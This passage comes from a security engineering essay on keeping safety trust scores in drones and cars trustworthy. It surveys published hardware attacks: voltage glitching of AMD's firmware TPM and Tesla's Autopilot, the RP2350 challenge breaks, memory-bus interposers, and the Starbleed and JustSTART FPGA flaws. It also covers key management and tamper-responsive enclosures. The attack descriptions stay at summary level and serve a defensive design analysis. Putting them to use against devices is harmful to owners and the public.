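But like S3A's decision module, the board protects only against dangers that its designers anticipated, so malware could fly the parcel smoothly to the wrong address without tilting too far. Fixed limits must also be loose enough to allow the most demanding legitimate manoeuvre, while a trust score would let the platform tighten them when the sensors become less trustworthy. The two approaches work well together if the analogue limits always apply and stricter limits depend on the score.

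Any single guard on the board can intervene, which makes failures to act less likely but unnecessary interventions more likely. If each of six guards triggered falsely once in 1,000 hours, the vehicle would have a false intervention about every 167 hours. One of the proposed guards monitors a radio tone and makes the vehicle land or cuts its motors when the tone disappears. Borghoff and colleagues designed the system for places where opponents jam radio signals, so a jammer could trigger this guard and bring down the vehicle.

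### Forcing a stop

Any gate that depends on evidence can be attacked by keeping the evidence from reaching it. If the gate allows full autonomy when evidence is missing, malware can avoid restriction by withholding the evidence. If the gate restricts the platform instead, anyone who can block the evidence can force a restriction without forging anything.

This adds little for an attacker who already controls the host. In Habeeb and Chen's unprotected quadcopter, any process on the companion computer could crash the aircraft. Outsiders gain more, because they would otherwise have no control over the platform. A jammer could cut off communication with a drone that waits for approval from the ground, and someone who dazzled the lidar could make the sensors disagree.

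Flooding a network with junk messages may delay a decision until it is too late. When Nikou and colleagues did this to their network, the average decision time rose from 423 to 539 milliseconds, though with only seven trials the size of the increase is very uncertain. The slowest decision took 656 milliseconds, just over the limit of 654.5 milliseconds, which is the time a vehicle takes to travel 20 metres at 110 km/h. They didn't attempt a real attack. In their example, an ambulance that is refused loses its green light, but the junction stays safe.

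A gate can tolerate short gaps in the evidence, but it then responds more slowly. Suppose it should receive ten records a second and 1% of them are lost at random. If it reacted to every missing record, it would intervene about every ten seconds. If it waited for three missing records in a row, it would intervene about once in 28 hours, and with five in a row, about once in 32 years. Five records take half a second, in which the drone flies 10 metres. Real radio losses tend to come in bursts, so the actual intervals between interventions would be shorter. A direct wire from the scoring circuit to the gate avoids most of these losses and is also much harder for an outsider to block.

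The safe response to a failed check depends on the platform. A small rover can usually cut its motors. A drone that did so at 50 metres would hit the ground about three seconds later at roughly 110 km/h. A car whose relay opened on a motorway could no longer receive braking commands unless a separate controller took over. In drones and cars, the gate should hand control to a simple controller that can still steer and brake, as S3A's FPGA did with its safety controller.

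Stopping under control can be dangerous too. A car that halts in a fast lane may cause a collision, and a fixed-wing aircraft can't hover. The designer therefore has to choose a fallback for each situation, such as pulling over at the next exit or landing at one of several sites approved before take-off.

The fallback also has to work without the component that caused the alarm. If the drone's score drops because of a false satellite signal, an automatic return to base would rely on the same false position. Landing straight down, using a downward-facing sensor to measure height, would avoid that error, but the drone would also need a way to check that nobody was underneath.

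## Physical attacks on the root of trust

Someone who has the drone on a workbench can directly attack the sixth premise, that the root of trust is intact.

Cars and drones spend a lot of time in the possession of people who could attack them. A car sits in its owner's garage overnight, and a repair shop may keep it for days. An army or a thief that takes a drone can keep it indefinitely. The owner may also have a motive, such as getting features without paying for them or altering the log in their favor after a crash. According to Chaos Computer Club's *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023), the summary of a conference talk, researchers who broke into a Tesla's entertainment computer could temporarily switch on paid features.

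### What an extracted key allows

A thief who extracts the delivery drone's signing key can choose any score, invent sensor readings that would produce it, and sign a record of both.

The company's server detects nothing wrong because the signature is genuine and the thief filled in the correct counter and previous hash. If the same key signs attestation reports, the thief can also forge a report with the server's latest nonce and the hash of the approved bitstream. An investigator who recomputes the score from the invented readings gets an exact match.

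The thief needs physical access to the drone only once. A dishonest repair shop could extract the key, hide it in malware on the companion computer and return the drone to service. The malware could then sign false scores by itself, so the third premise fails as well as the sixth.

Anyone with the drone on a bench can bypass the gate with a piece of wire and control the motors without the key. The key is valuable because others, such as the server that issues take-off clearances or an insurer who reads the log, rely on its signatures.

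### Listening between the chips

When a TPM is a separate chip, its messages to the processor travel along exposed wires on the circuit board, where an attacker can record them with a probe. *faulTPM* (Jacob, Werling and colleagues, 2023) explains that researchers have used this method to defeat disk encryption on computers that start without a PIN. The TPM releases the disk key after an approved start-up, and the probe records the key on its way to the processor.

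Listening to the bus doesn't reveal the signing key, because a TPM signs internally and never sends out its private key. But if the FPGA sends its scores to the TPM without authentication, an attacker who can replace messages on the bus can change a score from 0.30 to 0.95 before the TPM signs it. The authenticated channel described earlier would prevent this, as long as the attacker can't extract the channel secret from the FPGA.

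Encrypting the messages also protects secrets that have to cross the bus. Another solution is to run the TPM as firmware inside the processor, which leaves no external bus to probe. Jacob and colleagues point out that an attacker would then have to probe the silicon itself, which is expensive. But they add that a firmware TPM depends on the security of the processor it runs on, which they then attacked.

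### Faults in the supply voltage

A brief drop in supply voltage, called a voltage glitch, can cause a processor to make mistakes, such as skipping an instruction. If the skipped instruction is the one that rejects an invalid signature, the processor will run the attacker's software.

Jacob and colleagues used a glitch to attack the security processor inside AMD's chips, which starts before the main cores and runs the firmware TPM. They extracted a secret unique to that chip. The TPM's data is stored in ordinary flash memory on the circuit board, encrypted with keys derived from this secret, so they could then decrypt all of it. The attack took two to three hours of physical access to the computer. The parts cost roughly $200, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD TPM Exploit*, which lists AMD's Zen 2 and Zen 3 generations as vulnerable.

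A TPM normally also protects short PINs by limiting guesses. After 32 failures, Windows allows one attempt every ten minutes, so trying all million six-digit PINs would take about 19 years. Someone who has the TPM's contents can guess without limit on another computer. Jacob and colleagues found that Microsoft's disk encryption was then still as strong as the PIN, while a simpler design offered no protection. A drone has nobody to type a PIN when it starts, so it wouldn't have the PIN's protection.

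AMD's bulletin, *fTPM Voltage Fault Injection*, rates the problem as high severity. Cybersecurity Help's vulnerability database entry, *fTPM voltage fault injection attack in AMD processors* (2023), rates it as low and lists no patch. Both ratings are understandable, since the attack gives complete access but requires physical possession of the machine. The low rating seems about right for a data centre, but a drone maker should use the high one.

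### Tesla's driving computer

Some of the same researchers, from TU Berlin, also used voltage glitches on Autopilot, the computer that runs Tesla's driver assistance. In December 2023 they announced that they had gained full control of its operating system. They could read its program code and user data, and they extracted the unique key that the computer uses to identify itself to Tesla's servers. Press reports put the cost of the tools at about €600.

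That key does a similar job to a trust-score key because a remote server uses it to identify the machine it is connected to. Someone who has the key could impersonate the car's computer. *Voltage Glitching Puts Tesla's "Autopilot" Secrets on Display, Claim Researchers*, an article on a hobbyist site, mentions that the earlier attack on the entertainment computer could let people clone a vehicle's internal identity, which would make independent repairs easier. At the time of the article, Tesla had not publicly responded to the Autopilot attack.

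In *Glitching AP4*, Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues repeated the attack on the next generation of the computer, which Tesla introduced in 2023. They had to remove more components from the board, but the attack was otherwise mostly the same, and they found no new protections against it. On the one chip they measured, 292 of 60,083 attempts succeeded, or about one in 206. Their equipment made 33 attempts a second, so a success took about six seconds on average once everything was set up.

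A low success rate is therefore no protection if the chip allows unlimited attempts. With a success rate of 0.00486 per attempt, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is:

$$1-(1-0.00486)^n$$

This is about 5% for 10 attempts and 39% for 100. A chip that erased its keys after ten failed starts would make the attack much less attractive, although an attacker might be able to glitch the circuit that counts the failures. The count would also have to exclude ordinary failures, such as those from a weak battery.

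Kühnapfel and colleagues extracted the board's identity key and the key that protects Tesla's neural-network weights, but the chip's root key and one of its main encryption keys appear to be safe. The outcome depended on where the chip keeps each key while using it. The identity key passes through the security processor's memory, which the attackers could read. The hardware can also load a key directly into a protected slot, where software can use it but not read it, and the researchers recommend this whenever possible.

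A trust-score key in such a slot would be harder to copy. An attacker who controlled the security processor could probably still use the hardware to sign false scores, but only while controlling that chip. A copied key works anywhere for as long as verifiers accept it.

Another aim of the Tesla research was to let outsiders read camera recordings and other data that could help explain crashes, which Tesla's protection prevents. Hardware that stops an owner from rewriting a log can also let a manufacturer keep the log from an investigator. Signed records avoid some of this conflict if the manufacturer lets investigators read and check the records without sharing the key.

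### The RP2350 challenge

A separate microcontroller is often cheaper than an FPGA for a simple score, so it also matters how well small controllers resist physical attack. Raspberry Pi's RP2350 microcontroller costs about a dollar and has unusually good protection for its price, including circuits that detect voltage glitches and halt the chip. In August 2024, the company hid a secret in the chip's permanent memory and offered $10,000 to the first person to retrieve it within a month. Nobody did, so it doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year.

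Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* announced four successful entries in January 2025, along with another attack by a company it had hired. All of them needed physical access. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* describes which of the weaknesses a revised chip fixed that July:

| Method | Result | Revised chip |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupting the power to the permanent memory | Turned disabled debugging functions back on and exposed the secret | Fixed |
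| Voltage glitch during a restart | Ran unsigned code | Fixed |
| Laser pulse on the back of the chip | Made the signature check examine the wrong data, so that unsigned code ran | Fixed |
| Electromagnetic pulses | Left protected memory unlocked | Fixed |
| Imaging the memory with an ion beam | Read stored bits in combined pairs | Not fixed |

The entries were hard to develop. Marius Muench, who found the restart attack, said it took several months and involved many dead ends. *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) now describes the attacks and possible defences, so later attackers don't have to repeat most of that work.

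The electromagnetic pulses were too localised to trigger the glitch detectors. The detectors also missed more voltage glitches than Raspberry Pi had expected, and the company lowered its estimate of the cost of a laser attack. Similar detectors in other designs will probably also miss more glitches than their designers expect.

The ion-beam attack is slow and expensive, but it reads the stored bits directly and doesn't depend on a programming mistake. It currently shows only whether at least one of two neighbouring bits is a 1. Raspberry Pi therefore suggests storing each bit of a secret as either 01 or 10, which look the same in the image because both contain a 1. A better version of the attack might distinguish the two bits, so the company also suggests spreading a key over a larger block of data and hashing that block to calculate the key.

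Raspberry Pi had no remedy for the memory-power and laser attacks on the original version of the chip, so a drone maker that used it would have to replace the chips already in use.

### Leaks through power use

A chip draws slightly different amounts of power depending on the data it processes. In a side-channel attack, an attacker records the power use during many encryptions and looks for patterns that depend on the key. Recording doesn't disturb the chip, so a glitch detector won't detect it.

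One defence splits each sensitive value $x$ into random parts that combine to give the original:

$$x=x_1\oplus x_2\oplus\dots\oplus x_n$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means XOR, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. Each part is random, so an attacker who measures the chip's power use for only one part learns nothing about $x$. The RP2350's encryption software uses this method and also shuffles the order of its operations.

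In July 2025, Raspberry Pi offered another $20,000 to anyone who could extract that software's key through power measurements. Nobody had succeeded after almost six months, so the company made the task easier by turning off the shuffling, and extended the deadline to 31 October 2026 (*RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2*, 2026). The company's own tests could distinguish a key of all zeros from a key of all ones, but couldn't narrow down a normal key. The unclaimed prize is some evidence that the defence works, though a criminal or a government might pay more for the same result.

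Side-channel attacks can need hundreds of thousands or millions of recordings, and a safety layer may supply them quickly. If the drone's circuit attaches a MAC to each of 100 scores a second, it uses its MAC key a million times in under three hours. If it only signs once a second, it takes more than 11 days to use its signing key that often. The MACs that protect the last second before a crash therefore need particularly good side-channel protection, or a key that changes often.

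### Reading a chip with light

A laser can also read a chip instead of disturbing it. Petrie and Aarne (2025) note in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a report on securing AI chips, that attackers could use laser probing or tiny needles to read the registers and wires that carry a key.

With a physical unclonable function, scanning a switched-off chip doesn't reveal the key. But the chip has to regenerate the key before it can sign, and the key is then held in registers like any other key. Petrie and Aarne suggest arranging the enclosure so that nobody can reach those registers without destroying the structure that generates the key.

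### Memory interposers

Trusted execution environments on servers encrypt their data before sending it to ordinary memory chips. An attacker can observe the encrypted traffic with an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its socket.

The encryption on recent servers has a weakness that makes the observations useful. If $E$ is the encryption, $a$ the memory address and $x$ the data, then the encrypted value is:

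$$c=E_k(a,x)$$

Nothing else enters the calculation, so encrypting the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext $c$. An attacker who can't decrypt $c$ can still recognise when a value repeats, and gradually work out what the protected program is doing. Earlier processors for personal computers had stronger encryption, but manufacturers gave it up so that they could protect as much as a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

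Chuang, Seto and colleagues (*TEE.fail*, 2026) used this weakness to extract an attestation key from an Intel server that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. They built their equipment from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. A single signing operation was enough to leak a key. With the key, they could sign a report for software that had no protection. They could also present a genuine report from someone else's Nvidia processor as their own, much like the relay attack on the drone's server.

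Reports differ on how long the attack takes. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a figure of three minutes and adds that the attacker must also have compromised the operating system. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an engineer at Ritual, a company that uses these servers, gives about 15 minutes. Neither the time nor having to control the operating system is much of an obstacle for someone who owns the machine.

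TEE.fail was one of three such attacks in 2025. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, describes the other two. WireTap extracted the same kind of key from servers with an older type of memory, using equipment that cost about $1,000. Battering RAM used an interposer that cost under $50.

Intel and AMD both treat these attacks as out of scope. Intel has indicated that a software update can't change how its processors encrypt memory, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the company doesn't plan any fixes. In December 2025, however, AMD released protections against another out-of-scope attack that requires physical access, described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

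Few drones carry server processors, and a drone's memory is usually soldered to the board, which makes an interposer harder to fit. But the company's verifier might run on a server with one of these processors, and a stolen verifier key would let an attacker issue false clearances to the whole fleet. These attacks are also another reason to keep a drone's keys and intermediate results inside the FPGA, where there is no socket to tap.

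### Enclosures that erase the keys

The most direct defense against a physical attacker is to erase the keys before the attacker can reach them. Petrie and Aarne describe enclosures with a fine conductive mesh in the walls. Drilling or cutting the mesh changes its resistance or capacitance, which triggers a circuit inside to erase the keys. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, voltage glitches and sudden temperature changes. If the enclosure holds both the FPGA and the TPM, it also protects the bus between them.

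The sensors have to work while the drone is off, because that is when a thief would open it. They therefore need a battery. If they draw 20 microamps from a coin cell with a capacity of 220 milliamp-hours, it lasts:

$$\frac{220}{0.02}=11{,}000\ \text{hours}$$

That is about 15 months in storage. The designer must also decide what happens when the battery runs down. If the chip keeps its keys, a thief can wait for the battery to die before attacking it. If the chip erases them first, a drone stored too long can't fly until someone loads new ones.

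A mesh that acts as a physical unclonable function doesn't need a battery. The chip calculates its key from the mesh's electrical properties, so cutting the mesh destroys the key. But generating the key can take seconds, while active sensors can react in milliseconds. If someone opens the enclosure while the chip is running and the key is already in one of its registers, the mesh alone may react too late.

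False alarms are more of a problem on a drone than in a data centre. A drone may leave a heated depot and reach freezing air a minute later, and hard landings shake the mesh. If each enclosure triggered by mistake once in 100 years on average, a fleet of 10,000 drones would still lose the keys of about 100 aircraft a year.

Petrie and Aarne also consider tamper responses that permanently destroy the protected chip, so that nobody can use it after removing its safeguards. This might suit an AI accelerator in a rack, but a drone that destroyed its own safety controller in flight could fall on someone. A drone's enclosure should instead erase the signing keys and leave the controller able to land the drone.

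If a crash triggers the enclosure, the records already signed stay valid, but the hardware can no longer sign its final counter value. This makes the copies that the company received by radio more important.

The best enclosures seem strong. Petrie and Aarne found four devices with the highest rating under the FIPS 140 standard, made by IBM and Private Machines, and knew of no public break of any of them, though someone did break an older IBM device. They think governments could probably defeat even the best current enclosures. This limit is important for a drone that an opposing army might capture.

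### One key or ten thousand

No enclosure is certain to hold, so designers also have to limit the damage from one extracted key. Suppose the delivery company has 10,000 drones, and a thief steals one and extracts its key. The result depends on whether the drones share a key:

| | One key for the fleet | One key per drone |
|---|---|---|
| Drones whose scores the thief can forge | 10,000 | 1 |
| Drones that need a new key | 10,000 | 1 |
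| Does a forged record point to the stolen drone? | No | Yes |
| Extractions needed to forge scores for the whole fleet | 1 | 10,000 |

At three hours each, extractions from 10,000 drones would take 30,000 hours, or more than 14 years of full-time work, and the thief would need to get hold of every drone.

A shared key also makes a disaster more likely. If each of $N$ drones has an independent chance $p$ of a successful extraction in a year, the chance of at least one is:

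$$1-(1-p)^N$$

With $p$ at 1 in 10,000 and $N$ at 10,000, this is about 63%. On average, the thief could forge scores for about 6,300 drones with a shared key, but for only one with separate keys.

Real systems use shared keys, which are convenient but can let an attacker who breaks into one device compromise the others. Chuang and colleagues showed this on Secret Network, a blockchain that protects private data with a single master key held by every server. They extracted one server's private key and used it to obtain the master key, which broke confidentiality for the entire network. DACER, in which a car's control units check each other, also relies on a key that the units share. Anyone who opened one unit and extracted that key could work out the secret answers for all the others in that car, so a manufacturer should at least give every car a different key.

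Separate keys help only if verifiers also check which device is signing. Each Intel server in the TEE.fail attack had its own key, but many services accepted a report from any genuine Intel processor. An attacker with one extracted key could therefore forge reports for any number of nonexistent machines. The delivery company would prevent this by checking each report against its list of which certificate belongs to which drone.

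The keys must also be independent. If the manufacturer calculates every drone's key from one master secret and the drone's serial number, a thief who finds the master secret can calculate the keys for the whole fleet.

### Revoking a stolen key

Once the company learns that a key has been extracted, it can revoke that drone's certificate, and the other 9,999 drones can keep flying. But an extracted key produces valid signatures, so the company may see no sign of trouble until the thief makes a mistake.

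Short-lived certificates limit the damage from a stolen key without depending on everyone receiving a revocation notice. If each certificate lasts 24 hours, the key becomes useless within a day once the company stops renewing it. This helps verifiers that are often offline, such as other drones. But a drone that can't reach the company for a day also loses its certificate. The thief can also use the stolen key to request a renewal, so renewal should require more than the key, such as a recent inspection of the enclosure by a depot worker.

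Revoking a stolen key doesn't make old records trustworthy, because the thief can still use it to backdate a new record or to rewrite a whole flight and sign it again. Only records whose hashes reached the company or a trusted time service before the theft remain reliable. Schneier and Kelsey's changing secrets also help, unless the chip can recalculate its first secret from a permanent one and the thief extracts the permanent one.

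The same problem can expose a replacement key. Jacob and colleagues needed to extract the AMD chip's permanent secret only once. After that, they could reread the flash memory at any time and recover whatever the TPM had stored since. A company whose drone had this weakness would have to replace the chip as well as the key.

### Checking where the hardware has been

After TEE.fail, some services began to check that a server is in a secure data centre, or to accept only particular processors in known locations. Intel has also published a method called Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which a server's operator signs a statement that it controls the processor. Resetting the processor gives it a new identity and cancels the old statement. The engineer at Ritual considers the method the most important near-term development, but the tools for it weren't available at the time of the post.

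Drones have to work outside the secure building, so a drone's location can't show that it is safe. The company can instead look for periods when the drone was unaccounted for. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each device should regularly send an "all OK" signal, and that someone should investigate any device that stops. A drone that disappears for three hours has been gone long enough for the faulTPM attack, even if there is a plausible explanation for its absence. The company could refuse it clearance until someone has inspected the enclosure and replaced either the keys or the whole chip.

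This works for a drone fleet that returns to a depot every night, where someone can keep the drones powered and reporting. It works badly for private cars, which may be parked underground without a signal for a week. If the owner is the attacker, the manufacturer can infer almost nothing from a car that stops reporting.

Comparing records across the fleet can sometimes expose a copied key. If the stolen drone is back in service and its real record number 5,001 differs from a forged record with the same number, the company knows two parties are using the key. Malware on the drone could prevent detection by blocking the real record and sending only the forged one.

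### A second chip from another manufacturer

A design can also require two independent chips to sign every score. Petrie and Aarne propose running the same instructions on processors from different manufacturers and comparing the results. With three processors, the platform can follow the majority if one disagrees, although they warn that an attacker could use one compromised processor to sabotage the system.

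Each chip needs its own copy of the sensor data and must calculate the score itself. If one chip calculates it and the other just signs the result, an attacker who breaks the first gets both signatures. Each chip also needs its own key, because an attacker could steal a shared key from whichever chip is weakest.

A second chip adds only modest protection against a physical attacker. Both chips are on the same circuit board, so a thief who has one also has the other, and voltage glitches have worked on chips from several manufacturers. If one extraction takes three hours and the other takes five, the two together take eight. An enclosure that responds to tampering protects better against this attacker, as long as its battery lasts.

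## Flaws built into the root of trust

A flaw in a chip's design is present in every drone built with that chip. If each drone has its own keys, a thief who extracts the keys from one drone can't use them to break into the others, but separate keys don't help if all 10,000 drones have the same faulty signature check.

Attestation can't reveal a flaw that nobody knows about, because the flawed part helps to produce the report. If the firmware records the approved hash for a rigged bitstream, the server may still receive a report with a genuine signature and the right nonce. Attestation is more useful once the flaw is public, because the certificate identifies the chip model and the report gives the firmware version. The server can then refuse the affected models and versions, unless the flaw also lets an attacker forge those details.

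### Starbleed and JustSTART

*The Unpatchable Silicon* (Ender, Moradi and Paar, 2020) described a flaw called Starbleed in FPGAs from Xilinx, now part of AMD. The affected chips can load an encrypted bitstream and decrypt it internally, but a design mistake let an attacker make the chip reveal the decrypted contents piece by piece. Recovering one complete design took 3 hours and 42 minutes. The key that authenticates the bitstream is inside the encrypted file, so an attacker who broke the encryption could also produce altered bitstreams that the chip accepted as genuine.

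The newer UltraScale chips can also check an RSA signature. In *JustSTART*, Ender, Hahn and colleagues (2024) found that an attacker could bypass this check and start an unapproved design. The signature doesn't cover part of the file that affects whether the check takes place. They found the flaw by fuzzing, which means sending a chip many slightly altered files and watching for unexpected behaviour. In one 17-hour run, 2 of 32,768 files started a design with an invalid signature.

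| | Starbleed | JustSTART |
|---|---|---|
| Affected chips | All 7-Series, and Virtex-6 partly | All UltraScale and UltraScale+ |
| What the attacker needs | The encrypted bitstream and a configuration interface | A way to replace the stored bitstream or load another |
| What the attacker gains | Can read and alter the design | Can run any unencrypted design |
| Patch for existing chips | Impossible | Impossible |
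| Protection | Keep attackers away from the interface, or replace the chip | A fuse setting that makes the chip refuse unencrypted bitstreams |

Both attacks can sometimes be carried out without physical access. On some boards a networked processor loads the bitstream, and Ender and colleagues note that an attacker who takes over that processor also gains access to the configuration interface. Xilinx confirmed Starbleed one day after they reported it. The affected 7-Series accounted for about 35% of the company's revenue in 2018, and FPGAs can stay in service for decades. *Critical Starbleed vulnerability in FPGA chips identified*, an announcement from the researchers' Horst Görtz Institute for IT Security, quotes Paar as saying that only a new chip closes the gap.

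Xilinx argued that Starbleed was about as complex as known power-measurement attacks on the same chips, so it didn't weaken the chips' security. In *FPGAs*, a review for the security company NCC Group, Watson (2021) considers Starbleed simpler and cheaper. Watson seems right, and Xilinx's comparison also leaves out that Starbleed can be carried out remotely, while measuring a chip's power use normally requires someone to be next to it.

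According to AMD's *Design Advisory for UltraScale/UltraScale+ FPGA Series* (2024), JustSTART affects only devices that use RSA authentication without enforcing encryption. AMD told SecurityWeek that it believes the attack exposes neither encrypted bitstreams nor their keys. *CVE-2023-20570* (2024), an entry in the vulnerability database of the Spanish agency INCIBE, rates the flaw's severity at 3.3 out of 10. That score understates the risk to a safety layer, because a safety layer depends much more on running the right circuit than on keeping the circuit secret.

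A safety layer is also unusually likely to use the vulnerable setting, authentication without encryption. Its designer wants outsiders to review the scoring circuit, so there is little reason to encrypt it, and a signature seems to be enough. Ender and colleagues note that Xilinx didn't clearly recommend using encryption and authentication together, and that a US Department of Defense report recommends authentication alone to stop someone from swapping the bitstream. If the host can write to the memory that holds the drone's bitstream, malware could install the circuit that always outputs 0.95.

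Ender and colleagues advise makers to enforce both protections, because authentication stops Starbleed and encryption stops JustSTART. Encryption alone has failed on the newer chips too. Watson describes a 2019 flaw in an UltraScale+ start-up mode that relied only on encryption. The chip didn't authenticate the file's header, so an attacker might have been able to run other code.

### Bugs in root-of-trust firmware

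Many roots of trust also run firmware, which contains bugs like any other software. *MJOLNIR* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) used language models to look for such bugs in three open-source projects: Caliptra, a root of trust for data-centre chips; OpenTitan, a security chip used in Chromebooks; and OpenPRoT, firmware that checks a server's other components. None of them is made for drones, but they do the same jobs of secure boot and attestation.

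Mjolnir divides the work among several software agents:

1. One agent summarises the project's design, including deliberate precautions that look like mistakes.
2. Others examine one source file each, with a short description of the attacks the project has to resist.
3. A reviewer discards reports that the source code doesn't support.
4. Another agent tries to reproduce each remaining bug as a test in the project's own simulator or test system, without changing the code under test.
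5. The reviewer checks whether the test really demonstrates the bug.

The six targets contained about 72,000 lines of code, including part of OpenTitan's hardware design. The projects' maintainers confirmed 64 findings as previously unknown security bugs. These may include the same bug more than once, because 37 came from repeated scans of the same Caliptra firmware and MacDonald and colleagues didn't remove duplicates between scans. The other 27 came from single scans of the remaining targets. A missing precaution against voltage glitches also counted as a bug. Nobody demonstrated an attack on a chip in use.

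Three Caliptra maintainers labelled 138 findings without knowing which tool or model had produced them. On the 56 that more than one of them labelled, they agreed about half the time, which is no better than chance. One rejected 32 of these and another only 15, mainly because the stricter reviewer asked whether an attacker could exploit the bug on its own. MacDonald and colleagues settled the disputes, and at least eight of the 64 findings count as confirmed only because of their decisions. One of them works on Caliptra, which gives the team expertise but makes it less independent. The team is withholding the details until the projects have fixed the bugs.

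In a separate test, such a search missed at least half of the known bugs. MacDonald and colleagues listed 34 security bugs that Caliptra's developers had fixed between April and October 2026 in about 37,000 lines of code, or one for every 1,100 lines. Mjolnir found 10 of them with one model and 17 with a stronger one. In five scans of the Caliptra firmware with the same model, 16 of the 25 distinct problems turned up only once, so a single clean scan is weak evidence that the firmware has no problems.

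Some of the 34 bugs affected attestation itself. In one, the firmware recorded a measurement supplied by the caller instead of the one it had checked. A report based on that record could have a valid signature and still describe the wrong software. Several other bugs were in read-only start-up code, so a fix helps only chips made afterwards.

Similar mistakes have weakened the boundary around TrustZone's secure world, which some designs use to stop Linux from reloading the FPGA. AMD's *Missing Use of the Secure Flag in Zynq™ UltraScale+™ SoC Trusted Firmware* describes firmware that did not check whether a request came from the secure world, so ordinary software could potentially reach protected memory, use cryptographic functions and switch parts of the chip on or off. The flaw is rated 8.6 out of 10 for severity and affects versions up to 2025.1.

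AMD's *Zynq™ UltraScale+™ SoC Overwriting Protected Memory Regions Through PMU Firmware* reports that the chip's management firmware didn't check whether a processor was allowed to use the memory named in its request. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-0038* (2025) rates this flaw 6.6, and AMD's *Versal™ Adaptive SoC* describes the same kind of missing check in a newer chip family. These flaws are in firmware, so a maker can fix them with an update, provided it reaches every drone.

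### Hardware Trojans

A hardware Trojan is a circuit that someone hides in a chip during design or manufacture. It might leak a key or make the signature check accept one particular bitstream.

There is no good estimate of how likely a built-in flaw is, and the public evidence is thin. In 2012, Skorobogatov and Woods found that they could read the design out of an Actel FPGA through its debugging interface even with encryption switched on. Ender and colleagues call this a bug that "might be a backdoor". Such uncertainty is typical because a deliberate backdoor and a mistake can look the same from outside, but a buyer needs the same remedy for both.

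Chips also contain undocumented functions. The configuration hardware that Ender and colleagues tested has room for 32 registers, of which only 20 are documented. Writing certain values to one of the other 12 froze the chip until someone switched the power off and on, which would be a serious problem in flight. They also found an undocumented test mode for RSA signatures. Nothing suggests that the register or the test mode is a Trojan, but a Trojan could be hidden in the same way.

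Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a well-designed Trojan. If it responds only to one particular 64-bit value, testing every value at a billion per second would take about 585 years. Engineers can also compare a chip's power use with that of a trustworthy chip, but they need to have one, and a small dormant circuit may draw too little power to notice. Taking a chip apart and imaging its layers can reveal extra circuitry, but it destroys the sample and doesn't show whether the other chips are identical.

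An FPGA makes it harder to build in a Trojan aimed at the drone's trust score, because the factory doesn't know which circuit the buyer will load. A Trojan in the configuration hardware or the key storage would still work against any circuit.

The people who write the circuit are probably easier to attack. Watson suggests that a phishing attack on a developer could put a Trojan in the design's source code. The drone's maker would then sign the bitstream, the server would approve its hash, and every attestation would pass. Independently reviewing the source code is therefore at least as important for the drone as inspecting its chips.

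### Faults caused without touching the device

A voltage glitch usually requires a wire attached to the power supply. *Remote Security Threats and Protection of Modern FPGA-SoC Architectures* (Gross, 2023), a doctoral thesis at TU Munich, demonstrates one caused from inside the chip. Some chips combine a processor with FPGA logic and power both from the same network. Gross loaded malicious logic that made the shared voltage drop, which caused errors in software running on the processor.

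Malicious logic could also reach the processor's memory and peripherals. On a Zynq UltraScale+, it bypassed the hardware meant to isolate programs and devices from each other. Gross showed that it could compromise both secure boot and a TrustZone-based trusted execution environment.

All of this requires malicious logic on the chip. On the chips Gross used, software could load an unauthenticated bitstream even after a secure boot, because the manufacturer trusts the loading interface from then on. He also sent signals from a processor to FPGA logic by varying power use, at 16.7 kilobits a second with 2.3% of the bits wrong. Malware could use such a channel to activate a dormant circuit that has no visible connection to the host.

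An attacker can also use one circuit on an FPGA to attack another. *On the Security Challenges and Risks of Multi-Tenant FPGAs in the Cloud* (Zeitouni, Dessouky and Sadeghi, 2020) surveys attacks between customers who share one chip, including ones that leak secrets or cause errors. Most of these attacks require that the circuits share a supply voltage and that the attacker can load any logic. At the time, cloud companies did not let customers use the same FPGA simultaneously. A drone could meet both conditions if its scoring circuit shares an FPGA with image-processing circuits that the host can replace in flight.

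Some faults can occur without malicious logic. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses memory so intensively that bits change in neighbouring cells it has no permission to write. JackHammer, which Watson also describes, does this faster by using an FPGA's direct path to memory. A trust threshold stored in ordinary memory could be changed this way even if every access rule worked as designed.

These results matter more to the argument for hardware-rooted trust than the other flaws because they weaken the distinction between an operating-system attacker and a physical attacker. Oktenli's results for SATA assume an intact TPM, which is reasonable if only someone with physical access to the device can damage the root of trust. If malware can damage it too, a design can't assume both that the host is compromised and that the hardware is sound.

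Software attacks also spread more easily. Malware that could extract keys through a fault could run on every drone at once, so extracting the keys from a whole fleet might take about as long as extracting them from one drone.

So far this is a risk rather than a demonstrated attack on a safety layer. Gross attacked a processor's software and memory, not a scoring circuit in a vehicle. The distinction between the attackers still seems sound for a separate FPGA that the host can't reload, but it is doubtful for a combined chip on which Linux can load new logic.

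### What designers can do

Gross proposes letting only software in TrustZone's secure world load new logic. This makes it harder to insert a malicious circuit, but AMD's firmware flaws show that the boundary around the secure world can fail. A separate chip gives stronger protection because it has its own power network and memory. It should also have its own power regulator, and the host must not be able to write to the memory that holds its bitstream. If the host could, the JustSTART attack would work just as well on the separate chip.

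A second chip from another manufacturer helps more against a built-in flaw than against a thief. Two companies are unlikely to make the same mistake in their signature checks, so a flaw in one chip wouldn't by itself let malware sign a false score with both. The two chips still shouldn't run the same firmware.

Open designs let outsiders look for mistakes before an attacker finds them. Mjolnir could examine Caliptra because its source code is public, while Ender and colleagues had to work out the behaviour of Xilinx's chips from incomplete manuals, patents and experiments. The 34 bugs in Caliptra don't show that it is worse than a closed product, because outsiders can't compile a similar list for one. But publishing the source doesn't prove that the manufactured chip matches it, and attackers can read the source too.

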